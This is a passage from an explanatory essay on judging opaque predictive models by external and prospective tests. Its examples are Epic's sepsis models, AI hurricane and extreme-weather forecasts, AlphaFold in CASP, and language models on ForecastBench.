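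*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) also found late warnings from version 1 of the model in two Houston emergency departments. Half of the model's alarms for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

The mix of patients also affects performance. Patrick Lyons and colleagues tested version 1 at nine American hospitals in one network and found AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. AUROC does not depend directly on how common a disease is, but hospitals with a lot of sepsis tend to have many other very sick patients, who are harder to tell apart from septic ones.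 Dutta and colleagues saw the same pattern within their own hospitals, where version 2 reached 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

### Epic's other models

Other Epic models have had similar checks. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined 22 studies and compared the results with the company's own figures:

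| What the model predicts | Epic's AUROC | Independent AUROC | Range across tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.72 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.85 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.76 |
| Death within about a year | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.65 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | one test |
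| Admission from the emergency department | not given | 0.84 | one test |

The sepsis figure covers 922,754 cases. Some are probably counted twice, because the pool includes both Michigan studies, which drew on the same hospital over overlapping dates. The double counting could hardly change the conclusion, since none of the eleven pooled results came near the bottom of Epic's range.

All of these models are proprietary, yet two did almost as well in independent tests as Epic had reported, so secrecy alone does not explain why the others fell short. Patel and colleagues suggest that the models may have fitted their development data too closely, that patients elsewhere differed, or that conditions had changed since development. They also warn that researchers may be less likely to publish poor results, in which case the true averages would be even lower.

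The averages are a poor guide to how a model will perform at any one hospital. For each model with more than one study, Patel and colleagues attributed at least 93 per cent of the variation between results to real differences rather than chance. The readmission model's 0.51, for example, came from patients who received antibiotics by drip after leaving hospital. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run a model silently on their own patients before anyone acts on its scores.

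### The second version

Epic began developing a new sepsis model in February 2021, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, and released it in 2022. Version 2 is a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct errors left by the earlier ones. This makes it much harder to follow than a single weighted sum. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis, and let hospitals tune the model on their own records.

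Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it. Version 2 triggered the alarms while version 1 ran unseen in the background, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Version 2 did better at every site:

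| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Alarms that were correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis who set off no alarm. Wong and colleagues fixed the sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases that the model flags, at 60 per cent to compare the sites. The alarm level needed to reach that sensitivity differed between hospitals, so one hospital cannot safely copy another's. A score of 20 would set off an alarm in Michigan but be far below the level at Emory.

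The test also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the scores that early. These patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases in Michigan, so a model that catches 60 per cent of the rest catches only about 42 per cent of all cases.

### How often an alarm is right

Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct. It depends on the model's sensitivity and specificity and on the base rate, or how common the condition is among the patients tested.

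Among 1,000 patients like those in Michigan, 41 have sepsis. With a sensitivity of 0.60, the model flags about 25 of them. With a specificity of 0.83, it also flags 17 per cent of the 959 patients without sepsis, or 163 people. So 25 of its 188 alarms, or 13 per cent, are correct. If 200 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis, the same model would flag 120 of them and 136 of the other 800, and 47 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

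In general,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

An alarm multiplies the odds of sepsis by sensitivity/(1 − specificity), here 0.60/0.17, or about 3.5. If the odds were low before the alarm, they are still low after it. This is why MetroHealth, where sepsis was less than a third as common as in Oregon, had the best AUROC of the four sites but not the best positive predictive value.

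The calculation for 20 per cent assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the base rate changes, but often they do not. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of version 2 at three Boston-area hospitals. Sepsis was ten times as common among patients over 69 as among those under 34 (7 per cent against 0.7 per cent), yet alarms were correct less often for the older group (14 per cent against 23 per cent). Many older patients without sepsis had high scores, so specificity was only 68 per cent in the older group, compared with 99 per cent in the younger one. A hospital therefore has to measure its own positive predictive value to know what it is.

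### Scoring patients and scoring predictions

Version 2 produces a new score for each patient every 15 minutes, or 96 a day. Evaluators can measure its performance per patient or per prediction, and the results can be very different.

In per-patient scoring, evaluators usually take the highest score before sepsis began, or the highest of the whole stay if the patient never developed it. In per-prediction scoring, they check whether sepsis followed each score within a set time. Suppose a model scores a patient every 15 minutes. The score is above the alarm level for two hours in the morning, then drops, and sepsis begins that night. Per-patient scoring counts this as one success. Per-prediction scoring with a four-hour limit counts eight false alarms in the morning and 16 misses in the four hours before sepsis.

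In the Michigan part of the 2026 study, 13 per cent of alarms were correct when counted per patient. If each prediction is counted separately, staff would have had to check 69 high scores to find one that was followed by sepsis within four hours. At the other three sites, this number ranged from 24 to 60.

Tuttle and colleagues compared per-patient and per-prediction scoring on 31,951 hospital stays, using a version of the model that the hospitals had not tuned. The AUROC was 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction. For each correct alarm, there were about six false alarms with per-patient scoring and 24 with per-prediction scoring.

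The researchers give two main reasons why per-patient scoring overstates a model's performance. First, it uses the time sepsis began to choose which scores to count, but nobody knows that time when the model produces the scores. Their version counted only scores from the last eight hours before sepsis, so it ignored earlier false alarms for the same patient. Second, patients without sepsis had little time to set off a false alarm because they stayed for a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

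The per-prediction figure also depends on how it is calculated. Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each hour of the stay and averaged the results, so they compared patients who had been in hospital equally long. Wong and colleagues pooled all the predictions and got AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 with a four-hour limit. Tuning may explain some of the gap, but the harder hour-by-hour comparison probably does too.

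Hospitals often mute repeat alarms to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this by silencing the model for eight hours after each alarm, the per-prediction AUROC fell to 0.53. They think early false alarms suppressed later alarms that would have come closer in time to the sepsis.

Whether to evaluate the model per patient or per prediction depends on how the hospital will use the score. Per-patient evaluation is reasonable if a high score puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay. A doctor who must decide immediately whether to act on an alarm needs the per-prediction figure.

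### What the two versions suggest about opacity

Version 1 had a simple form and performed poorly at new sites, while the more complex version 2 performed better on the same patients. This is evidence against judging how reliable a model's predictions are by how simple the model is.

But the comparison is not a clean experiment, because Epic changed several other things along with the form:

- Epic trained version 2 to predict Sepsis-3, and Wong and colleagues used Sepsis-3 to judge both versions. Version 1 had learned a different target.
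- The four health systems had tuned version 2 on their own patients, whereas version 1 came from records at other hospitals that were about a decade old.
- Only version 2's alarms reached staff. They may have led doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that form part of the Sepsis-3 definition, which would make the alarms look more accurate. Wong and colleagues found no change in the rate of sepsis, so this effect was probably small.

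Tuning cannot be the whole explanation, because Tuttle and colleagues got a per-patient AUROC of 0.86 without it. Isolating the effect of complexity would require training a logistic regression and a tree model on the same records, with the same inputs and target, and testing both at the same new sites.

Anyone inspecting version 1 who saw antibiotic orders among its inputs would have had reason to suspect a leak before any hospital used it. Testers found the problem anyway by discarding scores from after treatment began, and they can run the same check on a model they cannot read. When Wong and colleagues ran this check on version 2, its AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found no fall under Sepsis-3 when they kept only scores from before the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures. But when they kept only scores from before the first test for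 lactate, a blood marker that doctors check when they suspect sepsis, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Some of version 2's accuracy may therefore still come from doctors' suspicions.

### Updates and the track record

Epic released version 2 of its model in 2022. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, but the first large test at several health systems did not appear until February 2026. Test results are evidence only about the version tested, so if Epic replaces version 2, evaluators will have to test the new version.

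Tuning a model at each hospital further divides the evidence on its performance, because each hospital then has its own version. Tuning also takes a lot of data. Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters, according to Patel and colleagues. The two small rural hospitals in Dutta's study together had about 11,200 in five and a half months, so either alone would need nearly three years to collect that many.

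*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes a related problem for users called update opacity, which occurs when experts cannot tell, on inspection, why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. For example, a doctor might see two patients who are alike in all relevant respects, one before an update and one after, and get different diagnoses from the model. The new diagnosis is not necessarily better, even if the update made the model more accurate overall. Most explanation tools do not help, because they explain only the current version.

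Hatherley discusses a measure of this disruption, the compatibility score, which is the share of the old version's correct outputs that the new version also gets right. Suppose the old version was right in 850 of 1,000 cases and the new one is right in 900. If the new version's 100 errors were all in cases the old one got right, compatibility would be 750/850, or 88 per cent, and doctors would see 100 new errors in cases where they had learned to trust the model.

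Hatherley argues that model updates differ from changes in medical guidelines, even if doctors often don't know why the guidelines changed. Hatherley's reasons are that human experts can answer questions about why their advice has changed, and that a small update to a model can alter its outputs drastically. The problem is milder for a readable model such as a logistic regression, because anyone who has the weights of both versions can see which ones changed. For an opaque model, evaluators can at least run both versions on the same patients, as Wong and colleagues did, and list the cases where their outputs differ.

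### What TRIPOD+AI asks researchers to report

Many of these disagreements were hard to resolve because published figures came without the details needed to compare them. *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)* describes numerous reviews that found the same fault in studies of medical prediction models. A 22-item checklist called TRIPOD appeared in 2015 in response. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, replaced it with a 27-item list that also covers machine learning. Among other things, it asks researchers to:

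- define the outcome and the time span of the prediction, and say how they determined the outcome
- list the inputs and say when staff measured them
- explain how they chose any alarm level
- describe how the test data differ from the training data in setting, patients, inputs and outcome
- report performance with its uncertainty, for important groups of patients and across hospitals where possible
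- report any updates to the model and how the updated version performed
- provide the model in a form that others can test, or state what restrictions apply

Readers would have learned about the antibiotic orders from the checklist's item on inputs and about the use of billing codes from its item on outcomes. But the checklist sets no minimum accuracy, and researchers can comply while testing a secret model if they state the restrictions. It also applies to published studies, not to sales documents. Patel and colleagues took Epic's figures from the company's model briefs, which only people at institutions with access can open.

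## Forecasts recorded before the outcome

Held-out data can leak into training, and a company can stop outsiders from seeing how it tested its own model. A prospective test avoids most of these problems because testers record the predictions before anyone knows the outcomes. The outcomes therefore cannot have leaked into the model, and changing the model later cannot improve forecasts it has already made.

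### What an early record rules out

The statistician Philip Dawid built a theory of assessment on such records in "Statistical Theory: The Prequential Approach" (1984). "Prequential" combines "predictive" and "sequential". The forecaster states a probability for each event after seeing the outcomes of the earlier ones. Dawid's prequential principle is that an assessment of the forecaster should depend only on the forecasts made and the outcomes that followed. It doesn't matter how the forecaster arrived at the numbers, or what the forecaster would have said if events had gone differently. On this principle, evaluators can judge an opaque model in the same way as a readable one.

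A simple test of this kind compares the number of events with the number forecast. If p stands for each stated probability, then

z = (number of events − sum of p) / √(sum of p(1 − p))

Suppose a model gives a 30 per cent chance of rain on each of 200 days, and it rains on 75 of them. The expected number is 60, so z = 15/√42, or about 2.3. If the probabilities were right, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about one time in fifty. The calculation is valid even if the forecaster learns from each outcome or replaces the model halfway through, provided each probability was recorded before its outcome. The test is crude because forecasts that are too high on some days can cancel out forecasts that are too low on others.

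Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a theory deserves more credit for predicting a fact than for accommodating one its author already knew. In "Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting" (2004), Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober imagine two scientists. Penny builds a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers from all the data. Annie's theory may fit well only because she overfitted, matching random noise as well as the real pattern.

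The size of this danger is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose someone fits a formula with k adjustable numbers to n observations by least squares, the formula is flexible enough to include the truth, and the noise has variance σ². Then

average squared error on the data used = σ²(1 − k/n)

average squared error on new outcomes for the same inputs = σ²(1 + k/n)

With 20 observations, increasing the number of adjustable parameters from 2 to 15 lowers the error on the data used for fitting from 0.9σ² to 0.25σ², but raises the prediction error from 1.1σ² to 1.75σ².

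Hitchcock and Sober conclude that accommodation, or fitting a theory to data already in hand, is a fault only when the scientist fails to guard against overfitting. If we know that the scientist penalised the theory for its adjustable parameters, we may even prefer it to one that made successful predictions, because it rests on more data. Successful predictions matter most when we cannot check the methods, as is usually the case with an opaque model. Outsiders rarely know how many versions the developers tried, and the number of weights in a neural network is a poor measure of how much it overfits, so they have no simple correction.

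A properly held-out test supports a model in the same way, since its developers did not use the test cases to build it either. But readers have to trust that the developers kept those cases separate, whereas anyone can check the date on a published forecast.

Forecasts recorded before the outcome can still be reported selectively. Suppose someone writes to 1,024 people about whether a share price will rise that week, telling half of them yes and half no. Each week, the sender drops anyone who received a wrong prediction and splits the remaining people in the same way. After ten weeks, one person has received ten correct predictions. To avoid being misled this way, evaluators need to see every forecast that was due.

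Waiting for outcomes also takes time, and a company may replace its cancer software before a five-year test finishes. Weather forecasters find out within days whether they were right, and their forecasts do not affect the weather.

### Hurricane forecasts in 2025 and 2026

The US National Hurricane Center forecasts the position and top wind speed of each Atlantic and eastern Pacific storm every six hours, up to five days ahead. After the season, its staff compare the forecasts with the "best track", a smoothed history of each storm that they compile from all the evidence. They do the same for the computer models that forecasters consulted.

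Most of those models solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere. AI weather models also start from a description of current conditions, but estimate what comes next from patterns in decades of past weather. In 2025 the centre used AI models in live forecasting for the first time, including one that Google DeepMind had developed with it. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett said that researchers were still working on how to show forecasters why an AI model had produced a given answer.

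Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, compared the official forecasts with the models on the same set of Atlantic cases. The average errors in position, in nautical miles, were:

| Hours ahead | 12 | 24 | 48 | 72 | 96 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 19.6 | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 111.7 | 173.1 |
| Official forecast | 20.4 | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 113.9 | 168.5 |
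| European physics model | 22.4 | 37.8 | 65.2 | 102.7 | 126.2 | 174.5 |
| American physics model (GFS) | 26.8 | 46.0 | 78.9 | 128.6 | 221.3 | 362.3 |
| Baseline | 41.0 | 88.8 | 191.0 | 293.5 | 377.2 | 428.8 |
| Number of forecasts | 193 | 170 | 135 | 103 | 78 | 59 |

The baseline is a simple formula that uses the storm's current motion and the usual behaviour of past storms, with no information about the state of the atmosphere.

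Cangialosi and colleagues write that DeepMind's model "slightly" outperformed the official forecasts from 12 to 72 hours. That fits their chart of skill relative to the baseline, where at 48 hours the official forecast removed 74 per cent of the baseline's error and DeepMind's model removed 78 per cent. But the difference seems more than slight when the two are compared directly, because DeepMind's error was 16 per cent smaller than the official forecast's at 48 hours and 18 per cent smaller at 72 hours.

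In the eastern Pacific, the official forecasts were slightly better at 12 and 24 hours, but DeepMind's model was better from 36 hours onwards. At four days, its error was 56.7 nautical miles, compared with 77.8 for the official forecasts.

The model had a smaller advantage in forecasting wind speed. Its errors were close to those of the official forecast in the Atlantic and larger at every interval in the eastern Pacific. At 120 hours the eastern Pacific error was 16.7 knots, compared with 14.2 for the official forecast and 12.0 for a specialised physics model.

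The 135 forecasts carry much less information than 135 independent ones would, because they come from about 11 storms and forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to have similar errors. The Atlantic season had 13 named storms, and DeepMind's model was not available for the first two.

The official forecasts were also not independent of DeepMind's model, because forecasters had begun to consult it during the season. The table therefore cannot show how well they would have done without it. Hogsett also said that the official forecast surpasses any individual model over many storms. In 2025 that was not true of Atlantic position forecasts at most intervals, although it may still have been true over a longer period.

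Google DeepMind (2026) says that its three-day forecasts are as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The 2025 results roughly support this for individual physics models. DeepMind's Atlantic error at 72 hours was 66.5 nautical miles, about the same as the European model's 65.2 at 48 hours. The official forecast's error at 48 hours was 49.2 nautical miles, so DeepMind's model was not a full day ahead of the human forecasters.

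The model did well again in 2026. WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports figures that James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre, compiled for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. DeepMind's position errors at five days were as much as 30 per cent smaller than the official ones. Its wind speed forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones, and the most accurate came from a method that combines several models and corrects their known biases.

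In October, Hurricane Isaias struck the Florida Panhandle. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models at first pointed towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model indicated the Panhandle from the start. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) adds that DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours three days ahead, while the main physics-based forecasts were late by a day or more. People remember cases like this because the result was striking, so averages over all storms are better evidence. Lowry reports that, on preliminary figures, DeepMind's model was also more accurate than the official position forecasts over the whole season.

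Most of the 2026 evidence comes from the Pacific. The Atlantic had ten named storms, of which only Isaias became a hurricane (NOAA, *Hurricane season wrap-up*, 2026). The eastern Pacific had 20 named storms, ten of which became hurricanes (Commander, *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*, 2026).

People need more from a forecast than a small average error. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the smallest errors in position, but its forecasts jumped back and forth from one run to the next. The official forecast moved steadily east, and Franklin thought it had settled on the right track sooner. Officials deciding whether to evacuate an island may reasonably prefer the steadier forecast.

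A model can be valid for one purpose and useless for another. In 2025 the European weather centre's AI model forecast storm positions about as well as DeepMind's, but its wind speed forecasts were less accurate than a simple average of past storms. In August 2026 its developers introduced a correction that cut the wind speed error by two thirds when they applied it to the 2025 storms. They already knew how the model had failed on those storms, so its forecasts since August are a better test of the correction.

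A long record also lets forecasters state their uncertainty without understanding where the errors come from. The hurricane centre's maps show a cone around the expected path, built from circles that would have contained two-thirds of its position errors over the past five years. The 2026 circle for Atlantic forecasts 48 hours ahead has a radius of 62 nautical miles. Anyone could draw such a cone for an opaque model with enough past forecasts. The cone would be less reliable if the developers had upgraded the model every year, because most of the errors would then come from older versions.

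### Whether AI models can predict record-breaking weather

AI weather models learn from past weather, so they may fail when conditions go beyond anything in the record. In "Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes" (2026), Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues tested three of them, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. They found the local records for heat, cold and wind between 1979 and 2017, and checked how well the models forecast later weather that broke those records. All three models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme the weather would be. They underestimated it more when the weather broke a record by a larger margin. HRES, the European centre's high-resolution physics model, did better. Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI models are structurally limited in their ability to extrapolate.

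Two papers from October 2026 dispute this conclusion. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, and Van Velthoven and colleagues both point out that the three AI models forecast an average. The models do this because their developers trained them to minimise squared error. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36 or 42 °C, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 39 °C, even though that temperature will not occur. HRES produces one possible course of the weather, which might show 36 or 42 °C.

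A forecast that averages many runs predicts too few records even if it is perfect. Suppose that temperatures at some place vary around the seasonal normal with a variance of 25, of which 16 is predictable and 9 is noise, and that the record is 12.5 degrees above normal. If the variation is bell-shaped, the temperature exceeds the record on about one day in 160. The perfect average forecast has a variance of only 16, so it exceeds the record on about one day in 1,100. A realistic single run has the full variance of 25, so it predicts records about as often as they happen.

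The problem should get worse the further ahead a model forecasts, because more of the outcome becomes noise and the average flattens out. Van Velthoven and colleagues reran the comparison for 2020 and found this in some of the models. FuXi predicted 1,096 record winds two days ahead but only 38 ten days ahead, while HRES predicted between 4,400 and 4,700 at both ranges. But Pangu-Weather's count did not shrink.

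The second objection concerns the choice of cases. Zhang and colleagues measured the size of the errors on days when a record actually fell. By the shrinkage formula for cases chosen by their outcome,

expected forecast given outcome y = y · 16/(16 + 9) = 0.64y

When the temperature just reaches the record of 12.5 degrees above normal, the ideal forecast is 8 on average, which is 4.5 too low. When it reaches 15, the ideal forecast is 9.6 on average, which is 5.4 too low. So the shortfall grows with the size of the record, even for a forecaster who uses the available information as well as possible.

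This removes one reason to think that the AI models cannot extrapolate, but it does not explain why HRES did better on the same records. If a single physics run consists of the predictable part plus random noise unrelated to the noise in the real outcome, the run's noise averages out, and the run also falls short by 4.5 degrees on average. Wessel and colleagues found that when a heat record was broken, HRES was warmer than the average of the European centre's other physics runs more than 80 per cent of the time. They attribute this to a single run not shrinking towards the average. That explanation seems incomplete, because an ordinary member of the set would be above the average only about half the time. HRES must have differed from the other runs in some other way, such as its finer grid or a closer match to the data that served as the truth.

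### Results for models that forecast probabilities

A fairer comparison uses ensembles, sets of forecasts that each show one possible course of the weather. If 10 members of a 50-member ensemble exceed the record, the forecast probability is 20 per cent. Evaluators can then score every day's forecast with rules that count both missed records and false alarms.

Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with the European centre's physics ensemble in forecasting heat over land in 2022. Three days ahead, the AI ensembles' Brier scores for heat records were 21 and 24 per cent better. A standard statistical correction improved the physics ensemble's score by 14 per cent, closing more than half of the gap, but both AI ensembles still did better.

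Between 39 and 45 per cent of the records were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2. The corrected physics ensemble did just as well on this measure, at 9 to 16 per cent, but it also predicted far more records than occurred. Counting only missed records hides this overprediction, which is another example of the forecaster's dilemma.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind, also over land in 2022. They scored the forecasts with a version of the CRPS that counts only the range beyond the old record. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18 to 34 per cent better than the physics ensemble on heat and 34 to 41 per cent better on cold. Ten days ahead, the advantage shrank to 2–10 per cent on heat and 9–17 per cent on cold.

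The results for wind were weaker. Two days ahead, three of the AI ensembles were 16 to 19 per cent better than the physics ensemble, but the fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29 per cent worse. Van Velthoven and colleagues then raised the threshold to two local standard deviations beyond the old record. At this higher threshold, ten days ahead, two of the three ensembles that had done well at the old record were about 5 per cent worse than the physics ensemble, and only ArchesWeatherGen was still better.

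For heat, raising the threshold in the same way seemed to help the AI ensembles, and their advantage at two days grew to between 55 and 62 per cent. Most of that gain came from days without such extreme heat. The physics ensemble predicted extreme heat about eight times as often as it happened, and the score penalised those false alarms. Only 28 cases of such heat occurred, where a case is one grid square at one time, and some belonged to the same heatwaves. On those cases, WeatherNext 2 had a larger average error than the physics ensemble. The AI ensembles were therefore better at avoiding false alarms, but there is little evidence about how well they predict extreme heat that does occur.

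Biegert and colleagues converted the older AI models' forecasts into probabilities. In most settings, the converted forecasts from GraphCast and FuXi contained more information about extremes than the physics model's forecasts, including at record-breaking thresholds. This suggests that the averages had hidden useful information.

### When the reference data decide the winner

Nobody measures the temperature everywhere, so researchers score forecasts against an estimate of the real weather. The two common estimates both come from the European centre. ERA5 is a reconstruction of past weather made with an older version of the centre's physics model. HRES-fc0 is the starting point of each live HRES forecast, and it uses a newer version of the model and a finer grid.

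For heat, this choice can reverse the ranking. Van Velthoven and colleagues took the same two-day forecasts of the same record-breaking cases in 2020 and changed only the data against which they measured the errors:

| Typical error on observed records | Heat, ERA5 (°C) | Heat, HRES-fc0 (°C) | Wind, ERA5 (m/s) | Wind, HRES-fc0 (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
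| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

All three AI models do better than HRES on heat when measured against ERA5, and worse when measured against HRES-fc0. A natural explanation is that each model does best against the data it resembles, since developers trained the AI models on ERA5. HRES does better on wind against both references. But when Van Velthoven and colleagues chose cases in which HRES and an AI model had both predicted a record wind, the AI model had the smaller error against ERA5, and the results against HRES-fc0 were mixed. HRES's advantage on wind therefore depends at least partly on choosing cases by their outcome.

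The two references often differ on whether a record was broken. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0, but only 317,268 were in both. When they switched from HRES-fc0, which they had used for their main results, to ERA5, the AI ensembles lost most of their advantage, and the physics ensemble scored better on records in forecasts for midnight Greenwich time.

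To help settle the matter, they used thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for station records was 10 per cent better than the physics ensemble's at 72 hours and 19 per cent better at 84 hours. WeatherGen's was 7 and 16 per cent better, respectively. The stations are not fully independent, because both references use their readings, but neither AI model learned directly from them. The evidence therefore favours the AI ensembles for heat but is still mixed for wind.

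All of these studies are retrospective. The researchers scored forecasts for 2020 or 2022 from models whose training data ended earlier, so the models could not have trained on the outcomes. But the AI ensembles were built after the weather they predicted, so their developers could have seen how earlier designs performed on those years. Weather centres have since begun to run AI ensembles every day, and researchers can use the stored forecasts to repeat the comparison on weather records broken from now on.

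The tests also provide little evidence about how a model performs in conditions unlike anything in its training data. A record temperature in one town may be ordinary in another, and a global model's training data include both towns. Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues tested extrapolation more directly in "Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?" (2025). They removed all strong tropical cyclones (Category 3 to 5) from the training data of the AI model FourCastNet and retrained it. The retrained model could not forecast Category 5 storms accurately. Averaging cannot explain the failure, because a copy trained on all the data also forecast averages and did better. When the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast some of them there, presumably because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

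### Blind tests of protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Working out the shape in a laboratory can take years, so biologists have long wanted to predict it from the order of the amino acids. Since 1994 they have tested their methods every two years in a contest called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have just found or are about to find, but have not published. Teams receive only the amino acid sequences and submit predictions, which independent assessors then compare with the laboratory results.

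The main score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much of the chain lies close to its true position. Assessors regard scores of around 90 as comparable to laboratory results. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a neural network from DeepMind, had a median score of 92.4 over all the proteins and 87 on the hardest group. The best team in 2018 had scored just under 60 on that group.

AlphaFold's results were so good that the organisers wondered whether DeepMind had cheated, the journal *Science* reported in 2020. The biologist Andrei Lupas therefore asked the company to predict the structure of a membrane protein that nobody had solved, so there was no answer to copy. His group had X-ray data on the protein but had failed for ten years to work out its structure from them. Using AlphaFold's prediction as a starting point, the group solved it in half an hour.

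Most biologists accepted AlphaFold's accuracy without a full account of how the network reaches its predictions. The contest is strong evidence because it is blind, includes many different proteins and has a clear measure of success. But it supports claims only about the kind of task it sets. In the 2024 round, the most recent with published assessments, predictions for single proteins were again very good. Teams also predicted how strongly drug-like molecules bind to proteins, and the best set of predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.42 with the laboratory measurements. The assessors estimated that about 0.73 was possible, given the errors in the measurements.

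In 2025 Matthew Masters and colleagues tested whether AlphaFold 3 and three similar models, which predict the structure of a protein together with a bound molecule, had learned the physics of binding. In one test, they took an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, and changed the amino acids at the binding site so that ATP should no longer bind there. In one version they replaced them with the smallest amino acid, which removed most of the attraction, and in another with bulky ones that filled the space. The models often still put ATP in its old position, in some cases so close to the protein that atoms overlapped.

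The researchers did not make the altered proteins and relied on chemical principles to judge what should happen, but a structure with overlapping atoms is physically impossible. The models had presumably learned where ATP sits in proteins of this family and gave too little weight to the changes. A contest that uses mostly natural proteins would rarely reveal this, because family resemblance and chemistry usually lead to the same prediction in natural proteins. Drug designers who want to know the effect of a mutation need a separate test of the models.

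### Live questions for language models

Tests of language models on past events easily leak the answers, so some researchers ask the models only about future events. Ezra Karger and colleagues set up the largest public test of this kind and described it in "ForecastBench" (2024). Every two weeks it issues a new set of questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Half come from prediction markets and similar websites, and a program generates the rest from regularly updated data, such as economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The organisers score the forecasts as the answers become known.

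In the first round, superforecasters (people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests) had a Brier score of 0.096 on 200 questions. Members of the public scored 0.121, and the best language model scored 0.122. By October 2025, with scores adjusted for question difficulty, superforecasters had 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had 0.101. The organisers calculated that models would catch up in late 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the 2025 gap is a poor guide to how today's best models compare with people.

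The comparison is less direct than the one for hurricanes. The hurricane centre scores all forecasters on the same storms, whereas the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and most of the models answered later ones. The ranking therefore depends on how well the organisers adjusted for differences in question difficulty. Models given the current market price can also score well on market questions by repeating it, and such a score would mainly reflect the market's accuracy.

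People and models have competed on the forecasting website Metaculus by answering the same questions before the outcomes were known. In its summer 2025 cup, a system from the British company Mantic finished eighth among several hundred entrants, most of them human. The contest had only about 60 questions, so luck could have changed the system's rank by many places.

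## Randomised trials, and predictions that change outcomes

Doctors and patients often change an outcome because somebody predicted it. Suppose software gives a woman a high five-year risk of breast cancer. If her doctor orders extra scans, they may find a small cancer that would otherwise have gone unnoticed until the sixth year, and the score will look right. If she takes a preventive drug and stays healthy, the score will look wrong. These responses distort estimates of the software's accuracy that are based on comparing scores with outcomes. Even an undistorted estimate would not show whether having the score made her better off.

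### Warnings that prevent what they predict

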